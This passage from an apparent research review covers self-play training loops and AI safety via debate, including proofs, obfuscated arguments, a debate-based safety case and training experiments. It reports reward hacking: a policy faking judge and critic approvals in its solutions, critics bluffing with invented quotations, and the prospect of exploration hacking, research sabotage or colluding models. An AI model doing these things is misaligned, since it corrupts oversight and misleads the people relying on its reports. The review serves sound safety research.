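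To favour useful sequences, Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator based on how a new sequence would change the learner's weights. They compare the direction of that change with the direction in which the weights have moved over the latter half of training so far. The closer the two directions are, the higher the reward. A sequence that the learner already predicts well would cause almost no change. Random bytes would cause changes, but not consistently in the direction the learner has been moving. A reward for difficulty would favour random bytes, because they are the hardest sequences to predict, even though there is nothing in them to learn.

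They then measured how well the learner predicted real data that neither network had trained on, including text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. As the amount of computing increased, the error fell along a curve of the form E + A/C^α, where C is the amount of computing, E is a floor, and α determines how quickly the error approaches it. The learner improved much more slowly on programs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, so adapting the programs to the learner helped. The learner also learned to do simple new tasks from examples in its input.

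The values of α were similar to those from training directly on real data. But α measures how fast the error falls with more computing, so similar values don't show that the errors themselves were similar. The learner can exploit repetition and nested structure in an English paragraph, but it has never seen an English word and can't know what one means, so it couldn't answer a question about Paris or write a usable email. Cowsik and colleagues call the work an "initial proof-of-concept". For now, it is evidence that some general skill at prediction can come from computation alone, though a usable assistant would still have to learn language and facts from another source.

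### Why the loops stall

Most of R-Zero's improvement comes early. According to its project page, the 4-billion-weight model gained 6.5 points in mathematics over three rounds, 5.5 of them in the first. Further rounds made the model worse. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern at every size they tried, though larger models began to decline later. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round.

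A model that sets its own problems can repeat itself. R-Zero penalises questions that share too many words with others in the same batch, but the task-setter can avoid the penalty by changing the story. For example, it could set one question about a farm where 20 chickens and rabbits have 56 legs between them, and another about a car park where 20 motorbikes and cars have 56 wheels between them. The questions share few words, but finding the 8 rabbits takes the same working as finding the 8 cars. The penalty also doesn't cover earlier batches, so the task-setter can reuse old questions.

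In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether R-Zero's new questions were equivalent to similar ones from earlier rounds. The share judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%. Over five rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose to 49.1, then fell to 42.9, almost exactly where it started.

To fix this, they translate each question into a short program with neutral variable names, so the questions about rabbits and cars look alike. The task-setter then loses reward when a new question resembles any earlier question, or the earlier questions as a whole. Old problems also make up 30% of the solver's training set. With these changes, the same model kept improving for all five rounds and reached 52.6. The method reduced repetition, but more than half the new questions were still duplicates by GPT-4o's count.

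Wrong answers are another cause, at least where no program can check the work. VentureBeat reports that 79% of R-Zero's majority-vote answers were correct in the first round, and that the share fell as the questions got harder. R-Zero's reward makes this worse because it favours questions on which only half the attempts agree, and such a slim majority is unreliable. Once the solver has trained on a wrong answer, it tends to give that answer more often, which makes the next majority larger but no more accurate. *J-Zero* (2026) replaces the fixed scorer with a judge that trains alongside the other two roles, though the judge can also be wrong.

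Absolute Zero avoids this problem because Python determines what a program outputs, but it can stall too. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, note that Absolute Zero's task-setter tends to drift towards trivial programs that return their input unchanged. They argue that these failures all happen because the loop keeps producing data without producing more for the model to learn.

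### Learnable information

A model with limited computing power can learn from problems it sets itself because some problems are easier to create than to solve. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product can take a very long time. A task-setter that starts with the primes can therefore set a problem whose answer it knows but could not have found. Absolute Zero's abduction problems work the same way, because running a program forwards is usually easier than finding an input that gives a certain output. The model learns nothing new in the sense of classical information theory, which ignores limits on computing power, since everything it writes comes from weights it already has.

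Liu and colleagues make this precise with a measure from earlier work called epiplexity. Take all the predictive models P that fit within a given size and computing budget, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the model's description, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data X using the model's predictions. For the best P, |P| measures the structure that a learner with this budget can extract, and the remaining bits are whatever still looks random to it. A thousand zeros and a thousand coin flips both have almost no structure, but the coin flips leave a thousand random bits and the zeros leave none. Good training data lies between these extremes and has a large |P|.

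Their condition for lasting improvement is that this learnable information must increase from one round to the next. They derive three requirements from it:

- Setting and checking problems must stay easier than solving them, and the task-setter and checker must improve as the solver does.
- The model's capacity must grow, through more weights or more computing per answer, so that it can absorb richer data.
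- The system must look for outside material that suits what the model is ready to learn, because a closed loop eventually runs out.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea by measuring the learnable information in Absolute Zero's three kinds of problem. Induction problems contained much more of it than the other two kinds, and problems from stronger task-setters also contained more. Larger solvers found more learnable information up to a point, but beyond that they found less, apparently because they began to memorise the data. During self-play, the amount fluctuated without rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the task-setter's problems became repetitive.

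This fits the theory, but the experiments were small, and none tested whether a system that met all three requirements would keep improving. Liu and colleagues warn that epiplexity is new and not widely validated, and that some learnable structure is useless for any task. The condition may also be stricter than necessary, since a loop could presumably keep teaching the model something if the amount of new structure stayed the same each round instead of increasing.

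R-Diverse complicates the case for outside material, because its model improved for five rounds on questions it wrote itself. Other models helped only to measure how similar the questions were. Repetition seems to have been the main obstacle, at least during those rounds, and a shortage of new information would matter only later. In SPADE, however, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that giving the task-setter documents was critical to its success.

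Even a small amount of outside data can widen the range of problems a model sets, beyond the range of the data itself. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 instructions each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. With no examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 produced about 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. The most varied set, which drew on a whole collection of 175 example instructions, contained about 29, compared with 20 in the collection itself. The test measured only variety and did not involve training a model on the instructions.

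Yu and colleagues also followed two models through repeated training on their own answers. In three rounds, the score of the smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, rose from 37.1 to 40.3, and that of the larger, with 7 billion, rose from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse. Yu and colleagues suspect that errors in the answers were accumulating, a weakness that also affects R-Zero.

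Their paper is mostly a research agenda, and it does not test the remedies it proposes, such as retiring problems that the model has mastered. They also survey the field and confirm that it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. Other tasks have no success rate, so it is hard even to judge how difficult a problem is.

### How much data is "zero data"?

The "zero" in Absolute Zero and R-Zero means that people supply no problems or answers for the reinforcement learning stage. Both start from models already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics and code. AlphaZero, which the name Absolute Zero echoes, started from random play.

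The results depend heavily on the model's earlier training. The same procedure added 10.2 points to the 7-billion-weight coder model's score and 3.2 to Llama's. When Yu and colleagues gave models no examples, each model's instructions formed a separate cluster, which suggests that the problems a model invents reflect what it has read. People also chose the kinds of problem, wrote the prompts and designed the rewards. In Absolute Zero they also provided Python, which supplies a correct result for every program the model writes and so largely replaces an answer key.

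"No supplied training problems" would more accurately describe these two systems and the optimisation work by Jiang and colleagues, which relies on Gurobi. Even that description doesn't fit SPADE well, because it draws on a corpus of documents. "Zero data" best fits the work by Cowsik and colleagues, because no real data ever changed their networks' weights. They did use web text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate, which they acknowledge leaked some limited information from real data. A company that says its model learned to reason from zero data could therefore be accurately describing one stage of training, even if the model as a whole learned from trillions of words that people wrote.

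## Why might arguing before a judge favour true answers?

Researchers designed debate for questions that a judge cannot answer alone or check by reading a single answer. If a second debater points to the weakest part of an answer, the judge may only have to settle that part. This favours true answers if false ones are hard to defend against a capable opponent. Researchers have examined that condition mathematically and by showing debates to judges.

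### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two models and a human judge. Both models see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The two models may give the same answer, so the rules never force a model to defend a false one.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, honesty is the winning strategy, and a model that trains against itself should learn it. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where one debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument and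 leaves out most of what someone could say about either place. That line is good evidence only if both debaters choose their strongest replies, just as a novice can judge from one game of Go who is better only if both players are trying to win.

Debaters can quickly narrow a long claim in this way. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count into two ranges, and her opponent, Bob, picks the range he disputes. She then splits that range.

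| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 | 15 below 50, 11 from 50 up |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 | 6 below 75, 5 from 75 up |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 | 2 below 88, 3 from 88 up |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 | 1 below 94, 2 from 94 up |
| 94–99 | 2 | 1 | 0 below 97, 2 from 97 up |
| 97–99 | 2 | 1 | 97 is prime, and so is one of 98 and 99 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 | 99 is prime |

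The judge sees that 99 is 9 × 11, and Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but she couldn't leave it out because her counts have to add up. The judge only has to add small numbers and test one number at the end. Doubling the range adds one more split, so a range of a billion numbers needs about 30 splits.

### What the comparison with complexity theory shows

Counting primes belongs to a very large class of problems called PSPACE, which a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it, such as its square or cube. The number of steps may grow much faster. To count the primes with up to n digits, a computer needs to store only the number it is testing and the total so far, but each extra digit gives it ten times as many numbers to test.

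Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any PSPACE question. Every such question can take the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

The formula means that Alice can make a first statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge H accepts her answer to the question q. Alice can always win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check.

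The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. Human judges may also keep believing a false statement, whatever the debaters say.

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment on images of handwritten digits, with a classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The liar had to name a false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest player won on only 74.4%. This result is encouraging, but the players could not lie about a pixel's value, whereas debaters can lie about facts. The players were also search programs that could consult the judge freely, so the experiment did not test whether training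 produces honest debaters.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could beat Alice because he knew which of her counts was wrong. He can count the primes below 100 himself, but he could not count all the primes with up to a thousand digits. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that this reliance on locating the error is a weakness in practice. When they had people debate physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is at fault.

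In a simplified example, two debaters argue about whether a huge number has smaller prime factors. A quick test can show that the number is composite without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without knowing where the factors are, and finding them could take impractically long.

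The judge can't simply reject every long argument that the other debater says must contain a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say this of a correct argument too. Every step the judge checks in the correct argument will hold up, but so will almost every step in a flawed one. If one step in a thousand is false, a random check has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

These obfuscated arguments are also easy to make. The dishonest debater keeps adding relevant claims that would be true about half the time if the debater's answer were wrong. The opponent can't refute them all, and eventually the debater has enough false premises to support the answer. Barnes and Christiano had already found fixes for evasive and ambiguous debaters, including cross-examination, in which a debater questions a separate copy of its opponent. They had no fix for obfuscation. They concluded that a judge could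 trust only arguments short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn them.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Two later proposals roughly match those two kinds of argument. In one, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the generator writes out its whole argument, the critic names one step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

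People disagree, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose the generator is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because it estimates that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters check the study, and the generator wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. This works only if small errors in such estimates don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this with a number K. If every estimate is within one percentage point of the true value, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K.

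The main limitation is that the generator must be able to write the entire argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach its answer through a short computation whose human-readable version is too long to produce. The debaters could then explore only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

### Prover-estimator debate

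*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. A prover divides its claim into subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question a human can judge.

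Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which would have to be true, and neither side can identify the false one. The estimator can assume that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. It then gives every subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance. If the prover bets that 90% is too low and a human checks the subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from an obfuscated argument.

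Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match any dishonest prover in this way without much more computing power than the prover. How much more it needs depends heavily on the number of subclaims at each step, because each additional subclaim multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by at least eight. The prover can therefore use only a few subclaims at a time.

An honest prover must also know the answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, and its argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100, because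 a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee an error somewhere.

If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, the estimator can defeat it. The method therefore fails by rejecting some true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones but could make it much less useful. Deeper debates are also more difficult, because the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d layers, or 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five layers. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that, and the computation it needs grows with the inverse square of the error it allows.

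Three of the authors later found an error in how the original theorem defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects the proof. The theorem still concerns ideal players, and an experiment that tried to train language models on this protocol failed.

### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

All these theorems assume that the debaters already know which arguments will convince the judge. A model in training has to discover them from verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for debaters who face a series of questions and receive a verdict on each debate, but never see the correct answer.

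A generator can keep winning with a false answer. Suppose the right reply would defeat its argument, but the critic gives a useless one. The judge rules for the generator, which then repeats the answer indefinitely. In a small example that Lechner and colleagues constructed, this leaves at least a quarter of all answers wrong on average, although the generator's expected number of losses is at most 1.5. The critic has no incentive to improve because it is scored on its worst case, where the generator is always right and the critic loses whatever it says. If the critic's score counts only the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5, however many rounds they play.

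In another example, opponents with this better scoring can still get half of all answers wrong, while debaters that cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues also define a "debate learning dimension", the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without using randomness.

These are worst cases built to prove a point, so they don't show that competitive debate usually teaches badly. Cooperation also depends on both models aiming for the truth, which debate is supposed to bring about. A developer who could already count on that would have less need for an adversary.

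The result about fallible judges is more worrying, because a few wrong verdicts can do far more damage when the model has only verdicts to learn from. If a problem has dimension d and the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes the model makes can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k errors, the number of mistakes is about k plus a smaller term.

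### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has sketched one based on debate. Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, describes training honest systems through scalable oversight as the initial focus of the institute's alignment team. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

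1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can. The developer needs evidence that the agent isn't avoiding certain winning strategies to stop training from reinforcing them, a problem called exploration hacking.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers nearly all the time. This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, stable arguments, and human judgements without large systematic errors.
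3. The agent's error rate stays low after deployment. The developer would keep debating the agent's work and retraining it while it is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. The agent would work in an offline data centre, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and the developer would reset the centre after each run.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. They don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, and they leave the evidence for stability blank. They expect the judge's random errors to average out over training, so that only systematic ones matter. Lechner and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, with a case in which randomly placed wrong verdicts cause an average of at least 1.5 mistakes each. The fourth claim would also fail wherever a single error could be catastrophic, which limits the argument to low-stakes work.

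### Does debate help a judge when nobody is trained?

A simpler test is to show a judge debates between existing models and see whether the judge's accuracy improves. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton found weak or no gains when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Some of the benefit in Khan's study may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

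In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the second setting, using programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. A generator solved the problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

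| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
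| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Both conditions held in the three critic-judge pairs that improved, and neither held in the other two. The experiment can't show whether both conditions are necessary, because it included only five pairs and none met just one condition. The explanation is still plausible, since a critic that is no more accurate than the judge can add little to the judge's own assessment.

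In the successful pairs, debate mainly helped judges spot incorrect solutions. Their approval rate for these was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than under consultancy. This would matter in training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for it.

Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. The theory relies on repeated exchanges that narrow a dispute to one checkable step, so these results are better evidence for a single independent critique than for debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it.

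Human judges seem to benefit more reliably. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But consultancy was a weak baseline, because the consultant had to defend the false statement as often as the true one, while every debate included a model defending the true one. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the consultant argue for its own answer.

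Among the models that judged the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models started far above the human participants, so they had less room to improve, but that can't explain Claude Sonnet 4's decline. Most of the other settings showed no gain comparable to the human participants' gain.

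Weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining verdicts significantly helped the model judges. When similar models deliberated, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This is a problem for developers who want to replace human judges with cheaper models during training.

### Group discussion

Many papers also use "debate" for an exchange without a judge, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In this setup, a model is rewarded for exposing another's error only if the developer adds such a reward. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adds one for mathematics problems with known answers.

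Three generators are trained to solve problems, and their solutions are shown to three "critics", which write revised solutions rather than critiques. A correct solution earns 2 points, with up to half a point added or taken away for length. A critic's training signal is its score minus twice the share of generators that were right. Ignoring length, if all three generators are right, a critic that gives the same answer gets 0 and one that introduces an error gets −2. If all three are wrong, a critic that finds the right answer gets 2. A critic therefore gets more for correcting a mistaken majority than for copying a correct one.

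Pulici and colleagues applied MADA-RL to a model with 1.5 billion weights and raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 39.9% to 41.9%. Training changed only a small set of added weights, so it took little computation. Two other versions of the same model, trained on much more data, scored 43.1% and 44.3%. The improvement from MADA-RL was modest, and the method needs an answer key to calculate the reward, so it can't replace a judge on questions with no known answer.

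## What happens when models are trained by debate?

When models train on a judge's verdicts, they may learn to write sounder solutions and find real errors, or they may learn to fool the judge. In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, training on an AI judge's reward without debate caused accuracy to collapse. Debate prevented the collapse, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. Three other projects from the same year had mixed results, and researchers disagree about whether training the critic helps.

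### Early experiments with hidden texts

In 2023, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train versions of its Claude 2 model to debate. Each question had two possible answers and was about a long passage that only the debaters could read. Two copies of the model argued for different answers without seeing each other's arguments, and a judge model chose between them. The winning copy received a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference, and the losing copy received a penalty of the same size. Anthropic also trained the judge, using the correct answers.

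On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so the rise mainly reflects a better judge. Anthropic found no strong link between how well the debaters argued and how often the judge was right.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training a model with 8 billion weights to debate raised a judge's accuracy by 4 points. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, was kept fixed. The debating model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side of a question, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. Training consultants, which argue without an opponent, produced no such gain.

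However, showing the judge speeches from two opposing consultants closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, even though neither had seen the other's. Debate's advantage may therefore have come more from giving the judge both sides than from rebuttal.

In both projects, researchers told each debater which answer to defend and measured the judge's accuracy. A developer who wants a better model also needs to know whether the model's own answers improve.

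### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested debate training on competition mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model being trained was an experimental model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was a smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

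They compared three kinds of training:

- In RLAIF, the judge reads the policy's solution and decides whether the final answer is correct.
- In debate, the judge also reads a critique of the solution.
- In RLVR, a program compares the final answer with the true one, which gives a rough upper limit on what the judge's reward could achieve.

The true answers played no part in the RLAIF and debate rewards.

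In a debate, the same policy plays both generator and critic. It reasons privately in each role, and the other player and the judge see only the rest of its output. Each player's reward, before any penalties, is its share of the judge's eight votes.

A debate has several turns, so the training method needs a way to assign credit for the result among them. For each problem, it picks one turn at random. The policy writes the earlier turns once and keeps them fixed while it writes several versions of the chosen turn. The debate then continues from each version to a verdict. Training updates the weights using only the chosen turn.

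If the method picks the critic's turn on the first section's question about whole numbers below 100, one solution, which ends in the wrong answer 31, stays fixed while the critic writes several critiques of it. A critique that points out the double subtraction might get seven votes, and a critique of the layout two. Because both critiques are of the same solution, the difference in reward comes from the critiques and the judge's randomness, not from the solution's quality.

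Users of the trained model would get only the generator's first answer. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. They are willing to let the critic lie if this improves the generator's solutions.

### Measuring the judge

An accuracy score can hide a bad judge. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge approves 96% of them without regard to quality, including 72 of the correct ones and 24 of the wrong ones. It is right 73% of the time but provides no information. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient:

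MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge approves, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions that it rejects, and FP is the number it approves. The careless judge scores zero, because 72 × 1 − 24 × 3 = 0. A judge that approves 70 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones scores about 0.58, and a perfect judge scores 1. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking, because it means the policy's answers are getting harder for the judge to assess correctly.

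### A small gain and a lasting plateau

The table shows the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on problems kept out of training.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| RLVR | 77.30% |

Training with true answers (RLVR) peaks 4.67 points higher than RLAIF, and debate, which doesn't use true answers, peaks 2.11 points higher. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that debate recovered 45% of the gap. This percentage is uncertain because the gap is small and its upper limit comes from a single RLVR run. If that run's peak were 75.85%, the lower end of their uncertainty range, the same 2.11 points would be 66% of the gap.

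They also report a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's, but warn in the appendix that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together depending on how hard the problem is. For example, with 100 problems and eight attempts at each, the standard error at 75% accuracy would be about 1.5 points if all 800 results were independent. If the eight attempts at each problem always had the same result, it would be about 4.3 points, or twice debate's gain.

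Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. RLAIF's accuracy fell as training continued, while debate's levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and stayed high. Stopping late therefore lowers accuracy much less with debate. A developer without an answer key would probably miss RLAIF's peak, so 72.63% is a best case for that method.

A level curve could also mean that the debate run was learning more slowly and hadn't started to decline yet. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate than for RLAIF, and only about half of each debate batch trained the generator's solutions. The three RLAIF runs differed only in their random seeds, so none tested the lower rate. Matches between checkpoints make a delay less likely. When the researchers paired each player with slightly earlier and later opponents, the generator stopped improving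 consistently after about 40% of the run and the critic after about 25%. They saw no clear cycling between strategies. A long RLAIF run at the lower learning rate would still be a useful test.

### How the policy fooled the judge

Under RLAIF, the policy learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic to its own solutions. About 90% of solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

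In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the letter on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the policy must count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy answered 128, reasoning that each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or already typed. It then made up remarks in which the critic found no flaws and the judge approved. The real judge also approved the wrong answer. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others.

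The judge's weights never changed, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during the RLAIF run and became more superficial. Debate prevented the impersonation, although the generator still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In a debate about the minimum of an expression, for example, the generator gave a value that the expression could not reach with any positive numbers. The critic pointed out this error in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against the solution.

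Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to protect the judge, but neither worked. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Making the policy write short numbered steps, which are easier to read, lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

### Critics that hack the judge

The critic can also fool the judge. In early debates without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before writing, whereas the generator has to prepare for any possible criticism.

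The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. The limits applied only to the visible critique, so the critic could still reason privately at length. They stabilised training, but they may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players, at least with current models and protocols.

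Even with limits, the critic became less honest. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but while it often conceded early in training, it rarely did later. A second prompt that asked for the strongest case against every solution led to the same behaviour. Some critiques pointed out steps the generator had skipped, and others complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real.

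Further tests suggest that the critic's main difficulty was persuading the judge of the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a useful signal, or too reluctant to change its verdict. The difficulty of persuading the judge may help explain why debate didn't get closer to RLVR, although Kenton and colleagues say they don't know why accuracy levelled off.

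### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To make the judge rely more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. With RLAIF, the generator quickly learned to hack this judge. Adding a critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the generator reply slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy was nearly as high as with the standard judge and a critique alone.

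The reply gave the standard judge no advantage. A longer debate may be useful mainly when the judge can't work through the problem alone.

However, the arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. The generator replied in bold and capital letters and accused the critic of dishonesty.

Training can still improve the solutions in such debates because the reward only has to favour correct solutions on average. Suppose a judge without a critic gives a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.7. If the critic's bluff lowers each score by 0.4, the correct solution still scores 0.2 more. An algorithm that compares solutions to the same problem would therefore push the generator in the same direction as it would without the critic. If the bluff is so effective that both solutions score almost nothing, the generator has little difference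 to learn from. This may be what happened when the critic had no word limit.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give a convincing but wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower but rose during training to about the usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge, however, kept inventing errors throughout training, yet the generator's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

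These results show that a reward can override an instruction. They provide much less evidence about a model with a harmful goal of its own, which might behave well during training to avoid being changed. Kenton and colleagues point out that two such models might also cooperate to fool the judge.

### Rising accuracy with a failing judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so judge hacking got worse.

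Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of them and assess solutions to them well, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic that already spots most real errors can increase its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differed in their models, judges and training methods.

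The two projects' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In both, critics learned to bluff and generators improved. The main difference is that DeepMind's judge stayed reliable for much longer, at least with the word limits in place.

### Choosing the best of many samples

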